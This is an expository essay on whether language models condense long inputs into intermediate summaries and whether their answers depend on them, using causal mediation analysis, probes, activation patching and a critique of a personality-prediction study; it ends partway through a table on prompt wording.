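# Do language models compress long inputs into compact summaries, and do their answers depend on them?

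## What it means for a model to summarise its input and use the summary

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. The input may be long, such as a contract, a set of medical notes or several hundred customer comments. Some researchers claim that a model first condenses a long input into a short intermediate summary and then answers from that summary. If so, people can read the summary to learn what the answer depends on, and correct the answer by correcting the summary, but reading it would falsely reassure them if the answer depended on something else.

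For example, a model might read a four-hundred-word restaurant review that describes a slow kitchen, a very good soup, and a waiter who forgot the wine and came back with a better one. Asked whether the customer would return, the model answers "yes". It may have summarised the review as "positive" and used that summary to answer. Or it may have answered directly from the words of the review, in which case the "positive" that a researcher later finds in its notes or internal numbers was a by-product that didn't affect the answer. The answer is the same either way, so we can't tell from it alone which happened.

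The basis for a model's answer affects how well it handles new inputs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research into the causes of model behaviour, gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal may come from an internal representation of toxicity, or from a superficial sign such as the mention of a particular demographic group. A model that relies on the toxicity representation is much more likely to behave well on requests unlike those in its training.

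### Where a summary can sit

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers then recalculate every list, one layer after another. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. The small version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 12 layers, so it produces 4,800 hidden states for a 400-token review. An operation called attention adds information from the hidden states of earlier tokens to each token's hidden state.

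Attention makes it possible for a model to store a summary in its hidden states. The hidden state at the last full stop in a review can contain information about everything before it, and a few such states may contain the gist of the whole review. The gist may occupy only part of each state, which researchers describe as a direction or a subspace. A direction is one axis in the space of hidden states along which a property such as sentiment varies, and a subspace has a few such axes.

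A model can also summarise its input in ordinary text. Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before their final answer. In that text, or when the prompt asks for one, a model may write a short description of its input, such as "the customer is satisfied overall" or a paragraph on someone's personality before a prediction about that person. Anyone can read this written summary, count its words and edit it, whereas even finding a hidden summary takes special tools.

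With either kind of summary, the model can still use the original input. The token at which the verdict appears can draw on the hidden state of "better" directly, without going through the full stop. If the model writes its summary as text, the summary and the full review are both in its context when it answers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write the probability of an answer as the probability of the reasoning steps given the question, multiplied by the probability of the answer given the steps and the question, so the answer is conditioned on the question as well as the steps.

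### Input, summary, answer

The claim is that the input X produces a summary M, which produces the answer Y. M is then a mediator, an intermediate variable through which X affects Y. X may also affect Y by a path that avoids M, called the bypass. Statisticians were asking how much of an effect takes each path long before language models existed.

The standard definitions come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001. One of his examples is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug thus acts on the disease directly and also by way of the aspirin. To separate the routes, write M(x) for the summary that the model forms by itself from input x, and Y(x, m) for the answer when the input is x and the summary has the value m. An ordinary run gives Y(x, M(x)). For a change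 of input from x to x′:

Total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Natural direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

Natural indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

The researcher measures the direct effect by changing the review while holding the summary at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the original review but gives the summary the value it would have had under the other review. Averaging each effect over many inputs gives the effect for the whole set.

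These quantities are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but a researcher can run a model on the same text as often as necessary. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias in GPT-2. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of a neuron, which is a single number within a hidden state, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man".

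They treated attention heads, the parallel attention operations within a layer, in a similar way. On sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, changing 10 of the 144 heads in the small GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all 144. Many of the other heads had the opposite effect, so the 10 matched only the net effect of all 144, and the effect may be less concentrated than this comparison suggests.

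An invented example shows how misleading correlation can be. Suppose a model is asked whether a reviewer would return to a restaurant, and a researcher finds a hidden state that seems to summarise the review as negative or positive. The table gives the probability that the model answers yes.

| Invented figures | Summary set to negative | Summary set to positive |
|---|---|---|
| Negative review | 10% | 14% |
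| Positive review | 86% | 90% |

Ordinary runs produce only the top left and bottom right cells. In those runs the summary always matches the review, and a classifier given only the summary predicts the model's answer correctly nine times in ten. The total effect of the review is 80 percentage points, but ordinary runs can't show how much of it passes through the summary, because the review and the summary always change together. When the researcher leaves a negative review in place and switches only the summary, the probability of a yes rises from 10% to 14%. The indirect effect is therefore 4 points, one twentieth of the total, and the direct effect is 76.

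The two parts add up to 80 because the invented figures are additive, but effects in a language model need not be. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, the treatment does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the treated patient recovers. The same could happen with a summary. If the top right and bottom left cells were both 10%, the model would say yes more than 10% of the time only when a positive review and a positive summary occurred together. The total effect would still be 80 points, but the direct and indirect effects would both be zero. Subtracting the direct effect from the total is therefore not a safe way to measure the effect through M. Pearl shows that,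 in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from x′ back to x.

When the indirect effect equals the total effect, M is a complete mediator. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) show in *Causal Abstraction* that this is equivalent to a causal diagram with no arrow from X to Y. Complete mediation is easy to achieve if M can be any size. In a standard model, the hidden states of one layer across all tokens are a complete mediator, because the later layers receive no other input, but they are too large to count as a summary. The claim becomes interesting only when M is much smaller than the input and still carries most of the effect, and experience suggests that a smaller M tends to carry less of it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a circuit, the set of components that researchers credit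 with a behaviour, typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in that behaviour.

How small M can be also depends on the question. Geiger and colleagues discuss a benchmark of restaurant reviews in which food, service, ambience and noise are separate concepts, each positive, negative or unknown. The word "positive" might be enough for a star rating, but it wouldn't help a model decide whether the restaurant suits someone who hates noise.

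### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input, such as its sentiment, from a model's hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies the hidden state h by learned weights W, adds a constant b and converts the result into a prediction: ŷ = g(Wh + b). If the probe does well on new texts, the property is decodable. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that researchers have drawn different conclusions from this result, some about the quality of the representation and others about how easily the property can be extracted. The probe may also pick up a correlate of the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that appears to detect a word's grammatical category but may be detecting which word it is. A flexible probe can also find patterns in noise, so researchers train the same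 probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the information is available. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from a model's hidden states when the model's own output was wrong.

Ablation means removing a component or a direction and measuring the effect on the output. The researcher may set the component to zero, set it to its average over many texts, add noise to it, or replace it with values from an unrelated input. To remove a direction w from a hidden state h, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along w, leaving h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. If the model then does worse at the task, this suggests that the component or direction contributed, although the loss may instead come from damage to neighbouring information.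 Mueller and colleagues report that when researchers ablate some attention heads, others compensate, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model normally makes no use of the removed part.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the hidden state from a run on another input. For example, a researcher runs the model on a positive review, stores the state at the final full stop, then inserts it at the corresponding place in a run on a negative review and lets the model continue normally. The standard score is the change the patch produces (the indirect effect) divided by the change that switching the whole input produces (the total effect). In the invented table, it would be 4/80, or 0.05. A score near 1 means that the patch produces most of the change in behaviour that switching the input would. The score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it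 becomes erratic when the two inputs lead to nearly the same answer. Geiger and colleagues note that some researchers count ablation as a form of patching. Researchers may patch a whole hidden state or only a learned subspace of it, but patching a subspace can affect the output through pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

### Four findings that researchers can confuse

These tools can show four things about a candidate summary: it is decodable, it is sufficient for the answer, it is necessary for the answer, and changing it changes the answer in the way its content predicts. Only the fourth shows that the answer depends on the summary's content, and none of the other three implies it.

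*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example in which information can be decoded from a model's final scores but doesn't affect its answer. Suppose the correct label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model gives its first possible answer a score of 0 and its second a score of Z − 2, then chooses the answer with the higher score. The second score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so Z can be recovered from it exactly. But both values are below 0, so the model always chooses the first answer.

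A summary is sufficient if the model can produce the answer from it alone. Barez and colleagues describe a test for hidden states that patches M into a run on a reference input with no information about the target, then checks whether the behaviour appears. For a written summary, the equivalent test uses a fresh prompt that contains the summary but not the review. Suppose the invented restaurant model receives only the word "positive" and answers yes 88% of the time. The summary is then sufficient by any reasonable standard. Yet in the table, when the model sees a negative review with a positive summary, it still says no about six times in seven. Sufficiency tests miss this because they remove the competing information that the bypass carries in an ordinary run.

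Yu and colleagues use a looser notion, the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that inserting a given chain of steps would turn a wrong answer into a right one with the question still in place. Steps that pass this test are enough in combination with the question, but the test does not show how much the question contributes.

M is necessary if the answer fails without it. For written reasoning, Yu and colleagues define a step's necessity by how often the answer is no longer correct after they corrupt that step and have a model rewrite the later ones. A sufficient trace can still contain much that is unnecessary. On GSM-8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, one version of their pruning method cut the average trace from 113.8 to 26.6 tokens while accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. Selection may explain part of the rise, since the procedure takes the correct answer as an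 input. The method also judges alternative traces partly on their coherence, so whether a step survives pruning doesn't depend only on whether the answer changes without it.

Even a necessary summary may have little effect on the answer. Suppose that blanking the hidden state in the restaurant model sends the probability of a yes to 50% for every review, good or bad, so the model cannot do its job without that state. Suppose also that switching the state from negative to positive still moves the probability by only 4 points, because the later layers need some normal value in that position but which one it is makes little difference to them. The invented model now has a summary that is decodable, sufficient and necessary, but its answers still depend mostly on the review itself rather than on the summary.

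To show a predicted change, the researcher must first predict how a new value of M will change Y, then set M to that value, leave X alone and look at Y. This tests for an indirect effect in a predicted direction. With a hidden summary, the researcher patches the state from a positive review into a run on a negative one and expects a yes. With a written summary, the researcher changes "satisfied" to "dissatisfied" while the review stays in the prompt. A second edit of similar size to something irrelevant, such as the restaurant's name, helps as a control. If the answer shifts just as much after that edit, it was responding to the disturbance.

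The size of an effect matters as well as its direction. When the restaurant model's summary changes, its answer moves in the right direction, but only by 4 points out of 80. A large enough experiment would find that shift statistically significant, but it would still be small. If patching the summary in one place has no effect, the same sentiment may still be present elsewhere. It may sit at the last full stop, at the comma before it and in the word "better", so a researcher has to change the other copies too before concluding that the model doesn't use its summary.

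## Personality profiles condensed into written summaries

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) make one of the most explicit claims that language models summarise before they answer. They gave models a person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to predict the same person's answers to nine others. From the models' reasoning traces, they concluded that a model first turns the answers into a short description of the person's character and then predicts from that description.

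The data came from 816 people in China who had filled in all the questionnaires online during the COVID-19 pandemic. The input was each person's answers to a 20-item test of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The prompt asked each model to play a specific person and listed that person's answers in words, such as "You have frequent mood swings: Agree". The model then rated statements from another questionnaire, such as "I keep my emotions to myself", on a scale from 1 to 7. The nine target questionnaires covered stress, coping, anxiety, self-compassion, resilience, intolerance of uncertainty, emotion regulation, risk perception and people's sense of their future. The models were given no examples of other participants' answers.

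Twenty answers to a personality questionnaire are a short input compared with contracts or medical notes. On a five-point scale, they fit into twenty digits, so a paragraph about them is longer than the data. The paragraph can still compress the detail, for instance by replacing several answers about mood with "prone to worry".

### The amplification coefficient

Liu and colleagues were less interested in whether a model got each person right than in whether it knew which traits go together. In the human data, for example, neurotic people may tend to report more stress. They calculated the correlation between every pair of subscales, the parts of a questionnaire that measure separate things, once from the human answers and once with the model's predictions. Then they fitted a straight line to the pairs of correlations:

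r(model) ≈ a + k · r(human)

The slope k is the amplification coefficient. If k is 1, differences between strong and weak relationships are as large in the model's predictions as in people. For Gemini 2.5, k was 1.42, so with the intercept a near zero, a human correlation of 0.30 would correspond to about 0.43 in the predictions. The points lay close to the line (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit). Every language model in the study had a k above 1. Shuffling the input items or asking one question at a time hardly changed Gemini's k. A baseline that weighted the input items by their similarity in meaning to the target question had a k of 0.99 and an R² of 0.52, so this simple matching doesn't reproduce the pattern.

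A good k or R² doesn't mean that the predictions for individuals are good. If a program gave every participant another participant's complete set of answers, the correlations among the nine target questionnaires would be exactly right, with k and R² both equal to 1, but the individual predictions would be worthless. Or suppose that neuroticism and stress correlate at 0.5 in people, and a program copies each person's neuroticism score as its stress prediction. Predicted stress would then correlate with neuroticism at 1, twice the human value, but with real stress at only 0.5.

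Liu and colleagues measured individual accuracy by correlating predicted and actual scores across people, then averaging the correlations over the subscales. They call this average r. With the 20 answers as input, five reasoning models scored between 0.374 and 0.442. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variation between people. Personality only partly determines stress or coping, so this isn't necessarily a failure of the models. That limit constrains any direct measure of accuracy, which is partly why Liu and colleagues chose to study the correlation patterns.

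Models with a higher k also had a higher r, and the relationship was nearly linear (R² = 0.95). Liu and colleagues infer that amplification is not an incidental artefact. But random errors in a model's predictions would lower both measures, so the relationship may arise only because some models predict less erratically than others.

### Why the models' correlations are too strong

People sometimes misread questionnaire items, or answer carelessly or in a bad mood, and these errors weaken the correlations in human data. Liu and colleagues propose that a model behaves like an idealised participant without this noise. They measured each scale's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the items on a scale agree more closely. It averaged 0.87 for the models and 0.75 for the people. In classical test theory, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(α₁α₂), where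 α₁ and α₂ are the reliabilities of the two scales. If both are 0.75, a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.30, and a model that reproduced the true values would have a k of about 1.33. When Liu and colleagues corrected the human correlations with this formula, the models' coefficients clustered around 1.

Amplification can also arise without any correction of human error. A least-squares regression that predicts stress from the 20 answers leaves out whatever those answers cannot predict, such as whether the person has just lost a job. Its predictions therefore vary less than real stress does. On the data used to fit the regression, the correlation between an input X and the predicted score Ŷ is

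corr(X, Ŷ) = corr(X, Y) / R

where Y is the real score and R is the correlation between Ŷ and Y. If R is 0.65, every correlation between the inputs and that target grows by a factor of 1.54. Yet losing a job is a real cause of stress, not an error in the questionnaire, so a k above 1 need not mean that a model has recovered a truer picture of anyone.

Liu and colleagues' linear regression amplifies correlations less when its predictions are noisier. When they added random noise, amplification (k) fell from 1.55 at the lowest noise level to 1.12 at the highest. They describe this as a near-causal link between noise filtering and amplification, but they added noise to the regression's predictions, not to a language model's. The regression can also amplify correlations more than Gemini does, even though it has no reasoning trace or personality summary.

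Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, came closest to a replication. They tested 14 versions of the openly available models Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires, using each questionnaire in turn as the input. The smallest models produced correlations that were too weak, with a slope of 0.52 for the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen. The largest instruction-tuned Qwen had a slope of 1.53. After correction for unreliable questionnaires, the larger models' slopes were still between 1.19 and 1.39, well above the values near 1 in the earlier study. Hsu and colleagues suggest that rotating the input may expose relationships that Big Five answers don't constrain. They also used different people and much smaller models, so the result is evidence against noise filtering as a general explanation but doesn't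 rule it out for the models that Liu and colleagues tested.

Others see the models' consistency as a defect. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer 68 questions on workplace psychology from profiles of real Lithuanian employees. A simulated respondent's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for a human's. They warn that over-coherent answers make reliability statistics look better than the human data would warrant, and the 0.87 above may be an example. The models also produced a significant indirect effect on four of seven paths where the human data showed none. These four effects may be real, since removing noise could make a weak effect detectable. The best model scored 0.81 for overall similarity to the human data, about the same as the 0.82 of a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial respondents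 from the answer frequencies and correlations of a real sample. The copula had the advantage of learning from other people in the same survey.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work in which simulated philosophers' views were also too strongly correlated across questions. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection. They gave a Big Five test to 244 models and found that four of the five traits collapsed into one, so the test was not measuring a human-like personality. Because those models answered for themselves, the finding bears only indirectly on an experiment in which models play particular people.

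### What the reasoning traces mention

None of this shows how a model gets from 20 answers to a prediction, so Liu and colleagues had other language models annotate the reasoning traces. An annotating model received a participant's 20 scores and a trace, and listed the items the first model had relied on for each predicted answer. From these lists, Liu and colleagues calculated each item's share of the total importance and compared the shares with the weights of a Bayesian ridge regression they had trained on the human answers. This is a linear regression that keeps its weights small unless the data support larger ones.

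When Liu and colleagues added up the shares for each of the five traits, the traces and the regression agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.981. For the 20 separate items, the correlation was much weaker, at 0.621 in the first version of the paper and 0.207 in a later version. The traces emphasise the right traits but don't single out the items that best predict the answer. The researchers call this a concept-driven strategy, in which the model infers a trait such as neuroticism and reasons from that rather than from the individual answers about mood and worry.

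If that is right, the selection and the compression are closely connected. The model picks out the relevant traits, and describing each trait in a phrase removes the differences between its items. The traces fit this account, but they also fit several less interesting processes. Suppose the regression gives four neuroticism items weights of 30, 5, 10 and 5%, and the annotator gives them 12, 13, 13 and 12%. The individual weights differ, yet both sets add up to 50%. Adding up items hides such errors, and a correlation over only five traits can easily be high. In the later version of the paper, semantic similarity alone also agreed with the regression far better by trait (0.790) than by item (0.087). A large gap between the two levels can therefore arise without reasoning from concepts, although the reasoning models did match the traits more closely.

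The item weights in the regression are also an imperfect standard. Answers to items about the same trait tend to correlate, which makes it hard to estimate each item's weight separately. A second sample of 816 people might give noticeably different weights to the items within a trait, while the sum of those weights stayed about the same.

A more basic difficulty is that annotation records what is written in a trace, which may differ from what the model computed. If a trace contains "this person is high in neuroticism", the annotator cannot tell which neuroticism answer mattered most and may list them all. The 20 answers also remain in the prompt and can affect the prediction through the bypass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether reasoning traces are faithful, meaning that they reflect the real causes of an answer.

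They found that the annotations agreed closely across combinations of reasoning and annotating models, with an average correlation of 0.934. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from the peculiarities of a single annotator, but it could come from knowledge that all the annotators share. Any of these models could guess that neuroticism matters for a stress questionnaire without reading a trace. A control in which the annotators received no trace would show how much of the pattern such guesses could explain. To measure how much the reasoning model relies on an item, a researcher could change that one answer from "Agree" to "Disagree", run the model again and compare its predictions.

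### Answers from the scores, the summary or both

Liu and colleagues next asked whether the descriptions in the traces were useful for prediction. Each model extracted the parts of its own trace that described the person as a whole. One summary describes someone "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative, and relatively pessimistic". It also describes the person as often overestimating the probability of negative events, which is close to an answer to the questionnaire on risk. A summary taken from a trace can therefore contain conclusions the model reached while making its prediction, as well as a condensed version of the input.

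Five models then made predictions from the 20 scores alone, from the summary alone, and from both. When given both, they were told they could refer to the summary as they saw fit. Liu and colleagues report these figures for individual accuracy (r) and amplification (k), with averages in the last row.

| Model | r, summary only | r, scores only | r, both | k, summary only | k, scores only | k, both |
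|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.361 | 0.376 | 0.402 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| GLM | 0.395 | 0.418 | 0.421 | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| Qwen | 0.399 | 0.432 | 0.435 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 1.61 |
| Claude | 0.403 | 0.442 | 0.445 | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.65 |
| Gemini | 0.345 | 0.374 | 0.389 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.44 |
| Average | 0.381 | 0.408 | 0.418 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.54 |

On average, the summary alone gives 93% of the correlation that the scores give, and it gives more than 90% for every model. The summaries therefore pass the sufficiency test, since a few sentences of description evidently preserve most of what these models can use to predict the other questionnaires.

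The summaries do not meet the stricter statistical standard that Liu and colleagues invoke. Their abstract, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes the compression as "analogous to generating sufficient statistics". A sufficient statistic keeps everything in the data that bears on an unknown quantity. For a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads in 100 tosses is sufficient, because the order of the heads and tails adds no information about the bias. All five models predicted better from the scores than from the summary, by 0.015 to 0.039, so the summaries seem to have lost some useful information.

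A claim about mediation concerns whether the summary reproduces the model's own predictions. r also doesn't show this, because it compares each condition's predictions with the human answers. Two sets of predictions for the same subscale that correlate with the human answers at 0.38 and 0.41 could correlate with each other at anything from −0.69 to nearly 1. Values near the bottom of that range are implausible for the same model on the same people, but only a direct comparison of the two sets would show how closely they match.

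Adding the summary to the scores improved r for every model, by 0.026 for DeepSeek, 0.015 for Gemini, and 0.003 each for GLM, Qwen and Claude. DeepSeek and Gemini were the two weakest models when they had only the scores, so the summary may help mainly where a model makes poor use of the raw answers.

Liu and colleagues give no standard errors or confidence intervals for these figures. A single correlation of 0.42 among 816 people has a standard error of about 0.03, ten times the gain for three of the models. The uncertainty in a difference between conditions should be smaller, because the same people appear in both, but calculating it would require the individual predictions. The gain has the same sign in all five models, which is some evidence against chance, though weaker than five separate studies would provide, because all five models worked from the same participants. Liu and colleagues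 do report a p-value below 0.001, but it is for the relationship between k and r across the 15 rows of results, not for the effect of adding a summary.

Liu and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the summaries contain "emergent, second-order information" about how a person's traits interact. The phrase should be read narrowly, because a summary written from 20 scores adds no new facts about the person. The model can, however, use general knowledge of personality to state a combination of traits that it would otherwise have to work out again. The change in the prompt might also improve the answers by itself, whatever the model did the first time.

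It is also doubtful that amplification depends on writing a summary. Hsu and colleagues took each answer directly from the probabilities that a model assigned to the response options, with no written reasoning beforehand, and the larger models still amplified the human correlations. Liu and colleagues likewise found a k above 1 for models run only in ordinary chat mode, with a prompt that asked for ratings in a fixed format. A model could still form a hidden summary in such cases, and Hsu and colleagues were able to decode related information from the hidden states. In the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama, probes predicted 78 of 96 combinations of input questionnaire and target subscale better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.29. Hsu and colleagues say that this does not show that the information mediates the answers.

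Liu and colleagues also caution in their limitations that their analyses are "primarily observational" and call for interventions to establish causality. They suggest modulating the amplification effect. A more direct test of the two-stage account would be to keep the 20 scores, change "prone to worry" to "rarely worried" in the summary, and check whether the predicted anxiety falls.

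## Why giving a model its own summary is a weak test

A popular way to test whether a model uses its summary is to copy the summary into a new prompt and ask the question again. Liu and colleagues did this with their personality profiles. Their five models predicted nearly as well from the summary alone as from the 20 questionnaire answers, and slightly better from both together. Such results show that the summary is useful for making predictions, but they can't show that the model's first predictions depended on it.

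### The second prompt starts a new computation

In the first run, the model reads the answers X, writes a reasoning trace that contains the summary M, and makes a prediction. The researcher then copies M from the trace into a new prompt, with or without X. The model recalculates every hidden state from this new text. The summary is now in the user's message instead of the model's own reasoning, and the rest of the first trace is missing. A reasoning model can also write a new trace, with another summary in it, before it makes a prediction.

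The second prediction is therefore a response to a different input. A researcher would have to change M in the first run to find out whether the first prediction depended on it. Pasting M into a second prompt keeps M the same and changes nearly everything around it. Similarly, a student who guesses the answer to a physics problem and then writes out a sound derivation may well be able to solve the problem from that derivation the next day, even though the first answer was a guess.

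The gain from supplying both the scores and a summary also fits the two-stage account slightly poorly. If a reasoning model always summarises the scores and then predicts from the summary, it already produces a summary when given only the scores, so a second one should add little. Yet the second summary raised DeepSeek's r, its average correlation with people's real scores, by 0.026. Summaries differ from run to run, so two may be better than one. In that case, the experiment measures the benefit of a second attempt rather than the role the summary played in the first.

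### A summary adds no information about the person

Let T stand for a person's real answers to one of the target questionnaires. The model writes M from X. Its weights and its random choices between words also affect M, but neither has any connection with this particular person's other answers, unless those answers were in the training data. It follows that

P(T | X, M) = P(T | X)

Someone who knows X and can make full use of it learns nothing more about T from M. In Shannon's information theory, the mutual information I(T; X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about T. The information in the scores and summary together is

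I(T; X, M) = I(T; X) + I(T; M | X) = I(T; X)

because the middle term, the information that M adds once X is known, is zero. A related result, the data processing inequality, limits what the summary can offer by itself: I(T; M) ≤ I(T; X).

A model's general knowledge of psychology doesn't change this. The model may have learned in training that anxious people tend to cope badly with uncertainty, and it may write that in the summary. But its weights are the same when it receives only the scores, so it can draw on that knowledge then too.

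Liu and colleagues' abstract describes the summaries as "synergistic information". In information theory, two sources are synergistic when together they provide information that neither provides alone. If two people each toss a fair coin, you can't tell from either result alone whether the coins match, but you can from both. A summary can't be synergistic with its own source in this strict sense, because it adds no information to the scores it was made from. Any real improvement must come from the model making better use of those scores.

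### Information that a limited predictor can use

A good reply to this argument is that Shannon's measure assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power, which no language model has. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so they contain the same amount of Shannon information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does. But the plain text is far more useful to any real reader.

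Xu and colleagues replace Shannon's measure with one that depends on the predictor. They start from a family V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule f takes an input x and assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. The uncertainty that remains about T is the lowest average surprise that any rule in the family achieves:

H_V(T | X) = lowest average of −log f[x](t), over all f in V

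They calculate the same quantity for a predictor that receives no input, H_V(T | ∅), and define the usable information as the difference:

I_V(X → T) = H_V(T | ∅) − H_V(T | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear rules with normally distributed errors of fixed size, it is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. It is close to zero for a realistic reader of encrypted messages, and decryption raises it. Computation can therefore create usable information but not Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise says that features computed from an input make existing information easier to use without adding any, so the data processing inequality still holds.

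When a model is given a summary M alongside the scores X, the relevant quantity is the usable information about T that M offers beyond X. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines this conditional quantity for general variables. Here it is H_V(T | X) − H_V(T | X, M), which can be above zero even though I(T; M | X) is exactly zero.

As an invented example, suppose two traits a and b are each either +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and a person's stress T is the product ab. A linear rule that receives only a and b can't predict stress at all, because neither trait correlates with T. Adding m = ab as a third input lets the same linear rule predict stress perfectly. This is the most charitable reading of the claim that the summaries contain "second-order" information about how traits interact, as in "worries a lot but plans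 carefully".

The reply explains how a summary could help a model that already has the scores, but the test is still weak. If plain text helps a codebreaker, she most likely hadn't already decrypted the message. Similarly, a large gain from a summary suggests that the model wasn't making full use of those combinations when it had only the scores. The gain is evidence that the model can use the information in the summary, but it doesn't show what the model was doing before it was given the summary.

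Across the 14 models that Hsu and colleagues studied, those with a more organised geometry of psychological traits in their hidden states also amplified the human correlations more (r = 0.68). They suggest that models differ mainly in how well their outputs use what the hidden states already represent. If so, a pasted summary might also help a model express trait information that it had computed anyway, even if it didn't need the summary as an intermediate step. The correlation is imprecise with so few models, and nobody has tested this idea by adding summaries to the models' prompts.

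The theory also offers a guarantee that does not apply to the personality experiment. Xu and colleagues choose the best rule from a family that must include rules that ignore the input, so extra input can never make the best prediction worse on average. A prompted language model is one fixed predictor without that guarantee, and an irrelevant or misleading paragraph can harm its predictions. Even in the theory, the value for a single case can be negative, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, meaning the predictor would have done better on that case without the input. A small average gain like the one in the personality experiment may therefore hide many people whose predictions became worse.

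Finally, any rewriting of X that helps the model increases usable information, whether or not it is a summary. The simplest rewriting is a second copy of X.

### Gains from repeating the prompt

In most language models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the hidden states at the first of 20 questionnaire answers can't contain information from the twentieth. If the whole list appears twice, every answer in the second copy can draw on all 20. A summary placed after the list gives the model a similar second pass, even if it doesn't help in any other way.

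A second copy of the same text can greatly improve a model's answers. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent each prompt twice in a row to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used standard question sets and two tasks of their own. With reasoning off, repetition improved results significantly in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them significantly in none. Their threshold for statistical significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant differences, split between gains and losses. In the most striking case, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was asked for the 25th name in a list of 50 and was right 21.33% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two.

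The second copy of the list involves no selection or condensing, and a program could produce it without a language model. If a researcher pasted a summary of the list into that prompt and saw a jump half as large, the jump would therefore be weak evidence that the summary had captured something important.

The effect of repetition depends on what is repeated. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets. Repeating the question doesn't give the model a second reading of the passage that contains the answer, which may be why the result differs. Leviathan and colleagues cite earlier work, first released in 2023, in which asking a model to re-read a question improved its reasoning. *Asking Again and Again* contrasts its null result with earlier reports that models do better when told to restate the question in their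 response. The benefits of re-reading and restating the question don't depend on a compact description of the input.

Repetition is a weaker explanation for models that reason before they answer. When Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, repeating the prompt produced five significant gains, one loss and 22 ties. They had expected this, since written reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt. The five models in the personality experiment were reasoning models, including a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a second reading of the scores would probably have helped them less than it helps a model that answers at once. But repetition may still explain their gains, which were also small, since it significantly helped in five of the 28 step-by-step tests.

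### Wording, length and framing

A summary repeats the input in a different form. Twenty answers in a fixed format become a paragraph of prose about a person, which is closer to most of a language model's training text. The model may use the paragraph more easily than the list, even if the paragraph adds no insight.

The effect of wording is hard to isolate because most rewordings also change the content slightly. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed words from questions by part of speech and gave the stripped questions to eight models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, two OpenAI models scored as follows.

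| Words left in the question | Limit on the answer, in tokens | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| All except articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar small words | 300 | 74.4% | 82.8% |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | 200 | 22.1% | 41.5% |
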